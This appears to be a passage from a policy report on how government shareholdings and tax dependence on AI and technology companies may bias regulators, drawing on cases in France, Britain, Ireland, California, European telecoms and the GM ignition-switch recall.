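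According to Electron Libre, Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, helped finance Mistral and is reportedly one of its shareholders. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the European Parliament's version of the AI Act would damage competitiveness. That September he and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. O therefore had a personal financial interest and access to the government, and the paper that France, Germany and Italy issued in November repeated much of the letter's argument. But Macron had been promoting French AI companies for years, so the government may already have wanted what O was lobbying for.

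One former minister's private interest may also have been more influential than the state's. As a founding shareholder, the former minister could expect to become rich if Mistral escaped regulation, unlike Bpifrance's officials.

### Britain's fund and its testing institute

Until July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran both the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, and Sovereign AI, a public fund that buys shares in British AI start-ups. ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains* reported that staff for the new fund would come from the institute. The UK government announced in early 2025 that the Sovereign AI unit had arranged a partnership with Anthropic. DSIT was therefore seeking business ties with a developer while testing its models.

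The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, then broke up DSIT. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, while science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. That department now handles enquiries about the fund's management, but it announced the fund's latest investment jointly with the Cabinet Office. The fund and the institute are further apart than before, but the same minister still speaks for both. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has responsibilities in both departments, according to Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*.

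The Sovereign AI website gives the fund's size as £500 million, but more recent reporting puts it at £640 million. According to DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, its investments are typically between £1 million and £10 million, and it keeps the individual amounts secret. The UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* reports that the fund had bought shares in five companies by the end of July and had supported 11 in all, some only with time on public supercomputers. Computer Weekly reported that, in exchange for that computing time, the fund obtained options to invest in some of the start-ups later.

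These stakes are also small relative to the value of the companies. In November the fund joined a funding round that valued the chip designer Fractile at more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). An investment of £10 million would have bought about 0.2% of the company.

The more troubling part of the fund's offer may be its help with regulation. ITPro reports that start-ups would get support to "navigate and shape regulatory innovation" as well as chances to sell to the government. An ordinary investor can hire lobbyists for a company, but this fund belongs to the same government as the regulator.

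### Which funded companies the institute might test

The AI Security Institute evaluates leading AI models, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Fractile and Olix, which is also in the fund's portfolio, design chips, so the institute wouldn't normally test their products.

Ineffable Intelligence is the most likely exception. David Silver, who used to lead reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, founded it to build systems that learn from their own experience rather than mainly from human writing. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, called it "a company at the very frontier of AI" when Sovereign AI (2026) announced the investment. There appears to be no public record of the institute testing Ineffable or any other company the fund has shares in.

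A bad test result would cost the government little money. If it halved Ineffable's value, the fund would lose £5 million on a £10 million stake. The bigger problem would be embarrassment for the ministers who had praised the company and announced the investment.

The institute cannot currently stop a release. It cannot even make a company hand over a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The government could still bias the institute's work by choosing not to request a test or by delaying publication, and outsiders would struggle to detect either. The government's stakes in AI companies would matter more if Parliament made testing compulsory. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary".

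The fund could also have a financial reason to favour strict rules. One of its five priority areas is trust, safety and assurance, which includes companies that test AI systems for others. Compulsory testing would bring those companies more customers and raise the value of the government's shares in them.

### The managing partner's investments

In October 2026 The Nerve, a British news site, asked the business department whether Suzanne Ashman, managing partner of Britain's Sovereign AI fund since May, had investments in AI companies. The department refused to answer because of the cost but mistakenly attached her financial disclosure to its reply. Williamson (2026), in *Tony Blair's daughter-in-law, who runs Britain’s Sovereign AI fund, stands to profit*, reports that she could profit from three start-ups that the fund has backed.

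Ashman was a partner at LocalGlobe and Latitude, two venture capital funds run by the investment group Phoenix Court. She is still entitled to a share of the profits from 17 Phoenix Court investment vehicles. Three of these vehicles hold investments in Olix and in CuspAI, which Sovereign AI has also funded. She invested in the third start-up directly. Phoenix Court put more money into Olix and CuspAI in the summer of 2026, after she joined the government.

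Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) states that Ashman takes no part in decisions that could involve her personal or financial interests, and that she agreed the details with the department's most senior civil servant. It also states that ministers had no role in her appointment. There is no public evidence that she took part in decisions on the investments in question. But the public learned about her interests only through a leak, so nobody outside the government could check whether she had stepped aside.

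According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*, the managing partner chairs the committee that makes individual investment decisions up to a set limit. If she follows the rule and steps aside whenever a company has links to her former employer, the committee loses its chair for some of its most important decisions. The fund's chair, James Wise, has remained a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton.

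The OECD's remedies fit this conflict of interest because it is a private one. Ashman could sell her interests, if the contracts allow it, or leave each decision to colleagues. Neither remedy would change the government's own interest in Olix and CuspAI, which would be the same under any managing partner.

### Whether the stakes themselves matter

In all three cases, governments were lenient with AI companies in which they held no shares. Wuhan permitted Baidu's taxis, and Germany and Italy opposed binding rules that would have applied to Mistral. Britain chose voluntary testing when it founded the institute in November 2023, more than two years before the fund bought its first shares. The wish for a strong national industry therefore explains most of this leniency, and also why the governments invested. Speaking for the fund in the House of Lords, the government said it wanted to "reduce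 our strategic dependence" on other countries, according to Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026).

A shareholding can give a state important rights over a company even when the money involved is insignificant. China's 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary gives the state a say over the chief editor, which a much larger passive stake would not. That control has made the company more obedient and has not reduced how much it is regulated. Bpifrance and Sovereign AI have not disclosed any comparable power over the companies they fund.

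State shareholdings could matter more if these governments change their minds about AI. A new minister can drop an industrial policy quickly, but selling shares in an unlisted company takes time and may mean a loss. Until the government sells, officials who want stricter rules would have to argue for them against colleagues responsible for the investment. China's golden shares are less likely to have this effect, because the regulator's fund bought them to strengthen its control and paid almost nothing.

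## Tax dependence on technology companies in Ireland and California

Ireland and California have far more money at stake in technology companies than France or Britain has in its AI start-ups, and that money comes from taxes rather than shareholdings. Ireland taxes the companies' profits, while California depends more on taxing their employees, who receive much of their pay in stock.

### Three companies and the Irish budget

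Three corporate groups paid about 43% of Ireland's corporation tax in 2025, or about €14 billion of the €32.9 billion collected. The percentage comes from a December 2026 report by the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's independent budget watchdog, as described in *Fiscal warning* (Turner, 2026). For 2024, Cronin (2026) estimates in *More concentration, more risk* that the top three paid 46%, and that two technology companies alone paid almost 40%. Cronin, an economist at the council, calls these estimates crude because the companies publish too little about their Irish subsidiaries. The Irish Examiner's *Ireland exposed as 46% of corporation tax comes from three firms* reports that the three are understood to be Apple, Microsoft and the drugmaker Eli Lilly.

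The finance department classes €18.8 billion of the 2026 receipts as "excess", meaning that activity in the Irish economy cannot explain it. Without that money, a surplus of about €8 billion would become a deficit of almost €11 billion. Politicians have nonetheless grown bolder about spending it, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s economy increasingly built on shaky foundations* (2026). Wages add to the dependence. Multinationals in three sectors account for almost €3 in every €10 of tax and social insurance, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s reliance on multinationals extends ‘far beyond’ corporation tax, warns watchdog* (2026).

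Cronin lists tighter regulation of the technology industry among the developments that could sharply reduce these companies' profits, and with them Ireland's tax revenue. Cronin is warning about budget planning, but the same risk creates a conflict of interest because it gives the government a financial reason to oppose tighter regulation.

### Why Ireland regulates Meta for the whole EU

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main European office. For Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Low corporation tax is one reason so many of these companies chose Ireland, so the same policy helped bring the country the tax revenue and the job of regulating them.

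The DPC investigates a company and sends a draft decision to the other national regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the DPC and these regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute with a binding vote. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

This procedure produces unusually good evidence about bias, because outsiders can compare what the Irish regulator proposed with what regulators from other countries wanted for the same conduct. However, the other regulators may have been too harsh, because they did not have to defend the fine in an Irish court and their countries would not lose much if the company left Ireland.

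The DPC is legally independent of ministers, but the government sets its budget. Its fines go to the Irish treasury, so a large fine helps public finances in the short run.

### Fines that other regulators forced up

In four decisions between 2021 and 2023, the EDPB made the DPC impose a much larger fine than it had proposed, or a fine where it had proposed none:

| Case | Irish draft | Final fine | Multiple of the draft's upper limit |
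|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, September 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million | 4.5 |
| Facebook, January 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million | 5.8 |
| Instagram, January 2023 | up to €23 million | €180 million | 7.8 |
| Meta's data transfers to the US, May 2023 | no fine | €1.2 billion | n/a |

WhatsApp had not explained clearly enough how it used people's data and shared it with other Facebook companies. Eight regulators objected to the draft decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), partly because they thought the fine was too low for such a serious breach, according to BIIA's *Ireland fines WhatsApp 225 million euros after EDPB intervenes*. The European Data Protection Board then gave the DPC "a clear instruction" to raise the fine, according to the DPC's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*. One reason was the worldwide revenue of WhatsApp's parent company, according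 to Mondaq's *Transparency matters*. WhatsApp seems to have expected a larger fine than the draft proposed, because it had set aside €77.5 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *WhatsApp in line for fine as data watchdogs resolve dispute*, though that sum may have covered more than one investigation.

The January 2023 cases concerned personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The multiples overstate the disagreement, because the EDPB also found that Meta had no valid legal basis for the advertising, a breach the DPC had not found, and ordered a fine for it. But the EDPB also demanded much higher fines for the breaches already in the DPC's draft. Its *Facebook and Instagram decisions* held that the proposed amounts were not "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

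### Was tax the reason?

The drafts were lenient by the standards of other European regulators. Meta is not thought to be one of the three largest taxpayers, which weakens the case that the DPC was protecting tax revenue. If it were, it should have been gentlest with Apple and Microsoft. But in October 2024 it fined Microsoft's LinkedIn €310 million, and no other regulator objected to the draft. Apple's treatment is more consistent with protecting revenue, because the DPC opened inquiries into the company in 2018 and 2019 but had announced no fine by the end of 2024. However, Apple earns much less than Meta from personalised advertising, so it may have given the regulator less to punish.

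The DPC has since proposed large fines without being overruled. It fined Meta €251 million in December 2024 and TikTok €530 million in May 2025, without objections from other regulators. It had already fined TikTok €345 million in 2023. The four largest of the 3,050 fines listed in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker are all Irish, and the fourth is the €390 million that Facebook and Instagram paid between them.

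These totals don't rule out earlier bias. Ireland regulates the companies with the highest revenue, so its fines could be Europe's largest and still be small for the companies that pay them. The DPC may also have learned from its defeats what the other regulators would accept. In that case, the later fines would be evidence that the EDPB is an effective safeguard, whatever the reason the DPC's draft fines were low.

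Workload is one explanation in the DPC's favour. At the time of the WhatsApp dispute, it had at least 28 open privacy inquiries into technology companies, ten of them into Facebook, according to BNN Bloomberg. But a shortage of staff explains slow decisions much better than it explains small fines.

Legal caution is a stronger explanation. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had no power to fine companies before 2018, and it has to be able to defend its fines in court. Its most criticised legal view, that Meta could justify personalised advertising by its contract with users, was less unusual than critics implied. Only ten of 47 regulators (Germany alone has more than a dozen) objected on points like this one, according to the DPC's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. However, according to the same account, the other regulators wanted larger fines, and legal doubts about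 the contract do not explain a low fine for poor transparency.

The EDPB also told the DPC to open a new investigation into how Facebook and Instagram use data. The DPC refused and announced that it would sue the board, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta fined €390 million over GDPR breaches* (2023). Simmons & Simmons' *A busy start to the year for the Irish Data Protection Commission* explains the DPC's argument that the EDPB cannot order a national regulator to begin a speculative investigation. The EU's General Court rejected that argument in January 2025. The lawsuit makes the DPC look lenient toward Meta, but most agencies would resist an outside body that tried to choose their cases.

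noyb, the Austrian privacy group that brought the complaints against Facebook and Instagram, makes the harshest accusation. Its *Irish Data Protection Authority gives € 3.97 billion present to Meta?* alleges that the DPC ignored an instruction to consider what Meta had earned from the breaches, and so spared Meta almost €4 billion. That is roughly the gap between the fine and the legal maximum of 4% of Meta's revenue. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the figure is better read as an upper limit.

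### Who enforces the EU's rules on AI models

Instead of repeating this arrangement for general-purpose AI models, the EU made the European Commission the only enforcer of the AI Act's rules for their developers. A company therefore cannot choose its regulator by opening an office in Dublin. Ireland has no control over individual cases, and the Commission collects no corporation tax, so it would lose no tax revenue if a developer moved from Ireland to the Netherlands.

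Irish regulators keep some power over AI. National authorities enforce other parts of the AI Act, such as most of the rules on AI systems that employers use to select staff. The DPC also still oversees companies' use of personal data to train models. In 2024 Meta paused, at the DPC's request, a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts, and it went ahead in 2025 after making changes. OpenAI and Anthropic serve European users through Irish companies. The conflict of interest therefore remains for privacy but is much weaker for model safety.

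### California's income tax and AI shares

California's largest source of revenue is its personal income tax. Technology companies there pay many employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promises to give the employee shares over several years. The state taxes the shares as wages, at their value on the day the employee receives them. If the share price doubles before then, so does the taxable income from those shares.

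Tax withheld on stock pay at ten large technology companies now comes to about $14 billion a year, or about 13% of all the income tax that California employers withhold, according to *California Economy and Taxes* (2026), from the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office. This tax has accounted for nearly 40% of the growth in withholding so far in 2026. Its share of total withholding was about 10% in both 2024 and 2025, and just over 6% three years earlier, CalMatters (2026) reported.

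These figures leave out Anthropic, whose stock market listing brought in about $1 billion of one-time withholding in November 2026. Listings may yield less than the state once hoped. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* that some employees have already sold shares in private offers or paid tax on shares when they received them, and that wealthy owners can borrow against their shares without selling.

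At the present rate, a lasting 10% fall in the ten companies' share prices would cost the state about $1.4 billion a year in withholding, plus lost tax on investors' gains. The budget could not easily absorb a much larger fall. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, reports that the Legislative Analyst's Office expects a deficit of $15 billion a year by 2028–29 even without a crash, and $35 billion with one. The office considers the boom a probable bubble and warns in *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) that the state's reserves would not cover the shortfall. In past crashes, revenue fell by 30% and stayed down for three years (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom's last budget used money from the AI boom to delay cuts to health care, so a fall in AI shares could fairly directly cause people to lose medical cover.

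### One bill vetoed, one signed

California's legislature has passed two major safety bills for frontier AI, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. The first, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly independent audit, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

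In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied whether or not anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and that it might hold back useful innovation. He mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies but did not mention the taxes they pay.

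Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require audits or ban the release of dangerous models, and the highest fine is $1 million per violation. Newsom said the law protected the public while allowing the industry to keep growing. It followed the advice of an expert group he had set up after the veto, which recommended more transparency.

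Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and signing of SB 53 do not show whether tax revenue influenced him, because the bills differed too much. SB 1047 would have cost developers more than SB 53, and under the decision rule set out earlier, a neutral regulator is also less willing to impose a rule when its total cost is higher. A governor who gave tax revenue no extra weight might have vetoed the first bill and signed the second, and so might one who gave it a great deal. SB 53 also applies mainly to the largest models, which was the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticised most. His signing of SB 53 makes that criticism a less convincing explanation for the veto, but it does not make revenue a better one.

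The state's dependence also changed little between the decisions, since stock pay at technology companies was about 10% of withholding in both years. The politics did change. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress had opposed SB 1047, as had OpenAI, Google and Meta, whereas Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Revenue could have influenced both decisions by limiting how strict a bill Newsom was willing to sign. Testing that would require similar bills from years when the state's dependence on the industry differed greatly.

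### A financial interest without a deal

A government can come to depend on a company's taxes without negotiating an agreement. The US government acquired its shares in Intel under a contract, at an agreed price, and a department holds them. Ireland's financial interest in Apple grew over decades as the company reported more profit there. There is no agreement that a court could cancel and no shareholding that the government could hand to an independent manager. Every minister whose department spends the tax revenue shares the interest. The digital dividend that Anthropic has listed as an option would extend that interest to the households that received the payments.

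The amount at risk is also harder to calculate than the loss on a share, because it depends on how likely a company is to leave. Suppose strict enforcement made one of Ireland's two largest technology taxpayers two percentage points more likely to move its profits abroad. Each pays roughly €5.5 billion a year on Cronin's figures, so the expected loss would be €110 million a year, more than twice the highest fine in the WhatsApp draft. An official could as easily assume zero or ten points instead of two.

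A government can reduce this dependence by saving the revenue. If Ireland put its excess corporation tax into a fund and paid for schools and hospitals from other taxes, losing a company would not force immediate cuts. According to Turner, the Fiscal Council recommends saving more, but the government plans to spend about 90% of the corporation tax it expects in 2028–2030.

### Would the companies leave?

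A company can lower its taxes by moving to another state or country, but moving is a poor way to escape a law that applies to everyone who sells in the place it left. The GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the company is based. If Meta had moved its European headquarters to another member state, it would have had a different lead regulator, quite possibly one that wanted higher fines. If it had left the EU but kept its European users, it would have lost the right to deal mainly with one regulator. Ireland could therefore have proposed the higher fines from the start without giving Meta much reason to leave.

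The threat is more credible when the dispute is about tax itself. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government joined Apple in fighting the order, partly to defend its control over tax policy but also to reassure other multinationals, and lost in September 2024. Cronin likewise expects companies' location decisions to depend on American tax, trade and industrial policy, and does not mention Irish privacy enforcement as a factor.

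In California, OpenAI warned Wiener in August 2024 that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. He replied that leaving would not help companies, because the bill covered any company doing business there. He was right that a developer that moved to Texas would still have had to comply, unless it gave up its customers in a state of 39 million people. Elon Musk, who had announced a month earlier that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, supported the bill.

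Moving a company's headquarters out of California would not by itself reduce the state's income tax revenue much either. The state taxes stock pay according to where employees worked while they were earning it, so revenue falls only if the engineers move too. Companies can more plausibly threaten to hire their next thousand engineers elsewhere, which they can do easily and without attracting attention. A safety law that covers products sold in the state, wherever they were developed, gives companies no good reason to do this, but officials may worry that the law will make the state seem hostile to business.

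Officials care where these companies are based. In 2025 OpenAI needed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to accept its conversion into a more conventional company, because he oversees the state's charities and a charity controlled OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that September that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving the state if he opposed the conversion. The company denied planning to leave. In October Bonta announced that he would not oppose the conversion and said he had secured commitments from OpenAI, including one to stay in California. Tax revenue may not have been his reason, because staying also keeps the charity under his office's oversight.

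## Safety and environmental regulation of companies that governments own

The effects of public ownership are easier to test than those of tax dependence, which usually affects a whole industry at once, because governments and private investors often run the same kind of facility under the same rules. In the United States, publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water systems break environmental rules somewhat more often than private ones. When power plants and hospitals break the rules, regulators fine the public ones less often.

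### Power plants, hospitals and water systems

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, the political scientists Konisky and Teodoro (2016) used Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records for two laws. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water systems from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people, and 89% of these were public. They chose these facilities because public and private ones do much the same work.

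They estimated how much more often a public facility broke the rules than a similar private one in the same state and year. They adjusted for each facility's earlier violations, the regulator's earlier actions against it, and the income, poverty, unemployment and ethnic makeup of the county. They also separated major air polluters from minor ones and adjusted for each water system's size, age and source of supply. To study penalties, they looked only at facilities that had already broken a rule.

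| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious ("high-priority") breach of the Clean Air Act | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Testing and reporting violations in drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
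| Any sanction after a Clean Air Act breach | About 1% less likely | No |
| Fine as part of a Clean Air Act sanction | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences in violations are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals violate the Clean Air Act in a given year, and public ownership adds roughly one percentage point. Testing and reporting violations are probably the best measure of how well managers comply, because managers are responsible for missed water tests, while a polluted river can cause a health violation that no manager could have prevented.

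The lower rate of fines is the strongest evidence that regulators are more lenient toward public facilities, though the study did not compare the size of the fines. The evidence for leniency toward public water systems is weaker, because a difference as large as the one found could easily arise by chance. Konisky and Teodoro argue that this difference still counts as evidence because their data cover practically every facility rather than a sample, but chance also affects which facilities break a rule and how officials respond.

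The comparison also did not adjust for power plants' fuel or age, although an old coal plant has far more pollution to control than a new gas plant. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large polluter, the differences in violations were no longer statistically significant. They think this is because the larger group mixes very different facilities. When the results came out, Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

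Other research on water systems is mixed. Wallsten and Kosec concluded in 2008 that ownership made little difference to compliance, although Konisky and Teodoro point out that Wallsten and Kosec's detailed results include several differences. In 2018, Allaire, Wu and Lall found that private systems complied better, using data on health violations at 17,900 American water systems between 1982 and 2015.

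These results are only indirect evidence about a government's financial interest, because one government usually owns the facility and another regulates it. Local governments own 87% of the public power plants and 95% of the public water systems, while the EPA and state agencies enforce the laws. A state loses no money when its regulators fine a city's power plant. States do own 84 of the 186 public hospitals, but Konisky and Teodoro's separate estimates for each level of government gave mixed results on enforcement, probably because some of the groups were small. Most of the leniency they found must therefore have a cause other than a regulator's wish to protect its own government's budget.

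### Why public owners are harder to punish

Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is mainly political. A company can often pay for new pollution controls by raising its prices. The manager of a city water system needs elected officials to approve higher charges, which voters dislike. Compliance is therefore harder for public managers, even if the equipment costs the same.

Public managers also have less to lose from a violation. A private company that breaks the rules may lose customers and investors, and in an extreme case the regulator can shut it down. The EPA could hardly shut down the US Navy or a town's water supply. Even a fine takes money from the same public the regulator is supposed to protect.

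Public owners can also contest enforcement through politics. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, but then won an exemption from Congress. Regulators who expect to be overruled in this way have good reason not to take enforcement action. They may also hesitate because they rely on a public agency's services or sympathise with its managers as fellow public servants.

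Konisky and Teodoro did not test these reasons separately. They took the reasons from earlier research, much of it case studies of one federal agency regulating another, so they may apply less well when a state agency regulates a city.

### Which reasons apply to a minority stake

Most of these reasons do not apply to a company in which the government owns only a small share. Intel does not need politicians to approve its prices, and it can still lose customers and investors. A fine on Intel would also fall mainly on private shareholders, whereas a fine on a company the government wholly owned would only move money between public accounts. If a federal agency fined Intel $1 billion and the company's market value fell by the same amount, the government would collect $1 billion and lose about $99 million on its 9.9% stake. Intel's value would have to fall by more than $10 billion before the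 fine cost the government more than it brought in.

The official responsible for the government's shares may see a fine on the company as a loss, because the money goes into the general budget while the investment falls in value. This is a reason to judge that official by something other than the share price.

The political argument applies better to a minority stake. A part-owned company can ask the department that holds its shares to intervene with a regulator, and that department has a reason to help. *Regulating Public vs. Private Operators*, a Regulation Body of Knowledge guide for utility regulators, says a government's promise not to interfere is less credible when the government owns the utility.

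### Telephone fees in Europe

European telephone companies provide more direct evidence about a government's own financial interest. In the late 1990s, most EU countries opened their telephone markets to competition while the state still owned much of the former monopoly. A new company had to pay the former monopoly a fee for every minute its customers spent calling the monopoly's customers. At first, these fees could take half of a new company's revenue. A high fee helped the state's company at its competitors' expense, and national regulators had the final say over the fees.

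Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, compared these fees in 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003. The governments' shares in the old monopolies ranged from 0 to 100%. Edwards and Waverman also scored each regulator's independence from 0 to 12, with up to one point for each of 12 formal features, such as fixed terms for its leaders, funding from the industry instead of the government budget, and powers it did not have to share with a ministry. The average score was about 6.5.

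They adjusted for the share of people living in cities, where telephone networks cost less per customer, and for the general fall in fees over the period. In their preferred model, state ownership raised the fee, in eurocents per minute, by

s × (2.618 − 0.344 × I),

where s is the government's share of the company and I is the regulator's independence score. With a regulator of average independence, full state ownership added 0.38 eurocents to a fee that averaged 1.07. One more point of independence would have reduced the extra to about 0.04. A simpler version of the calculation suggested that it would take about two points.

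For a 10% stake and a regulator of average independence, the formula gives 0.04 eurocents, or about 4% of the average fee. This assumes the effect grows in proportion to the stake. But a model that only considered whether the state owned at least half of a company fitted the data almost as well, so a small stake may have had no effect.

The formula also gives impossible results for some countries. In 1998 Austria owned all of its telephone company, and its regulator scored only 1.5. The formula implies that state ownership added 2.1 eurocents to the fee, but the entire fee was 1.82 eurocents, so it would have been negative under private ownership. The evidence that state ownership raised fees is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much it raised them.

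Having an independent regulator lowered the fee where the state owned a large part of the company, but made no clear difference where the state owned none of it. This makes regulatory bias a more likely explanation, because if countries with independent regulators had just favored competition more, they should have had lower fees under private ownership too.

The estimates' main weakness is that they come mostly from comparing countries, not from following each country as it sold its shares. Governments that kept their shares may have protected the old monopoly for other reasons, such as jobs or pressure from unions. Edwards and Waverman tried to correct for unmeasured differences in how countries designed their regulators, but they based the correction on the independence scores themselves, so it may not have removed the problem.

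An earlier study by Bauer (2003) also found higher fees under state ownership, but no sign that independence reduced them. It covered the same 15 countries in a single year, which is too few observations to rule out a benefit.

Australian electricity prices fit the same pattern. Regulators there have allowed government-owned distribution networks to have higher asset values and charge higher prices than private ones. This may reflect favouritism, but some state governments also set strict reliability standards that required more investment, which could also explain the difference.

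Unlike safety rules, telephone fees and electricity prices also transfer money directly from competitors or customers to the state's company, and nobody is physically hurt if the regulator is too generous to the company. An official who would allow a slightly higher fee might still refuse to overlook a dangerous product.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

The General Motors (GM) case involved safety, and the US government was GM's majority owner for part of it. In some GM cars, the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved 114 claims for deaths.

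The Treasury received about 61% of GM in July 2009, when it rescued the company from bankruptcy. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which is part of the Transportation Department, was responsible for finding dangerous defects and requiring recalls. It passed up several chances to investigate, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). Some came before the rescue and others after it:

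| Date | What happened | Treasury's stake in GM |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | NHTSA declined a proposal to investigate airbag failures | None |
| April 2009 | It ordered a study of a fatal crash but did not follow up | None, though GM depended on federal loans |
| February 2010 | Two employees read the crash study and reported nothing, and a third decided not to revive the 2007 proposal | About 61% |
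| May 2011 | A review of 22 vehicles ranked one of the GM models second for airbag-related injuries, but no investigation followed | About a third |
| February 2014 | GM announced the recall | None |

NHTSA had made the same choice in 2007, before the government owned the company, so the 2010 decision alone is weak evidence that the government protected the company because it owned it. The 2007 proposal already listed 4 deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes, and the agency's head of enforcement wrote at the time that the case "looks like one we want to jump on". The agency assigned an employee to monitor the problem, but the employee left in 2008 and nobody took over.

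The reasons for the two decisions were also similar. In 2007 an airbag investigator argued that the rate of complaints was no higher than for comparable cars. In 2010 the same investigator found that the rate was falling, and the employee who had considered reviving the proposal dropped the idea. NHTSA's staff also misunderstood when the airbags were supposed to inflate, so they did not connect the airbags' failure to the switch, even though a state trooper's report had suggested the link in 2007.

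The inspector general blamed poor data, training and supervision. One employee did the initial screening of about 330 complaints a day, and spent half the day on other work. In 2012 GM began sending reports in a file format that NHTSA's software could not read. As a result, the agency reviewed only one of 13 reports that may have concerned the defect. It did not notice the file problem until after the recall.

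NHTSA was also slow to act on companies in which the US government owned no shares. By early 2012 it had questioned one carmaker's incomplete reports, but it took no enforcement action until the company admitted in October 2014 that it had left out about 1,700 claims of death or injury. A maker of recreational vehicles failed to file required safety data for almost ten years before NHTSA opened an investigation.

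The audit found that from 2013 until the recall, NHTSA's first screener passed on only 3% of complaints about the affected GM cars for closer review, compared with about 10% of complaints overall. This gap could suggest favouritism, but it could also arise because the screener gave engine problems a low priority and many drivers would have described this defect as a stalling engine. A fairer test would compare complaints about stalling in GM cars with the same complaints about other makes.

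A government that owns a carmaker might also be too strict with that carmaker's competitors. In 2010, while the Treasury owned most of GM, NHTSA fined Toyota for being slow to recall cars that could accelerate unexpectedly. Some critics suspected that the government was helping GM. The inspector general concluded in 2011 that NHTSA had followed its normal procedures when it investigated unexpected acceleration in cars from Toyota and other carmakers.

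The recall came two months after the Treasury sold its last GM shares in December 2013, but a lawsuit explains the timing better than the sale does. During 2013, lawyers for the family of a woman who had died in one of the cars found that GM had changed the switch years earlier without changing its part number. In a 2015 settlement with prosecutors, GM admitted that it had failed to tell regulators about the defect.

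Ownership could still have had some influence in 2010, when NHTSA had more evidence of danger than in 2007. But it is not needed to explain what happened, because the agency had reached the same decision before the Treasury owned any shares, and its treatment of other companies had similar faults.

### Separating the owner from the regulator

The usual advice is to have one part of the government own a company and another regulate it. An earlier edition of the OECD's guidelines on state-owned enterprises called for "clearly separating the state's ownership role from its regulatory role", according to Bright Law's *Corporate governance and state-owned enterprises*. The current edition, *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), keeps this principle. Under it, for example, a ministry that holds shares in a railway should not also decide which competitors may use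 the tracks.

The principle is mainly meant to ensure fair competition with private companies, but it can also apply to safety. The OECD notes that regulators can face friction within the government when they act against a state-controlled company. Its guidelines are not binding, and it acknowledges that countries differ considerably in how far they follow them.

The guidelines also leave out many of the stakes that governments now hold in technology companies. They cover a minority stake only if the state controls the company in some other way, and a golden share only if its powers amount to control. They normally exclude companies that a government owns temporarily because of a bankruptcy, so they probably would not have applied to GM. They probably do not cover Intel either, because the US government does not control it. Yet the Commerce Department is both a shareholder in Intel and a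 licensing authority, which is the kind of double role the principle is meant to prevent.

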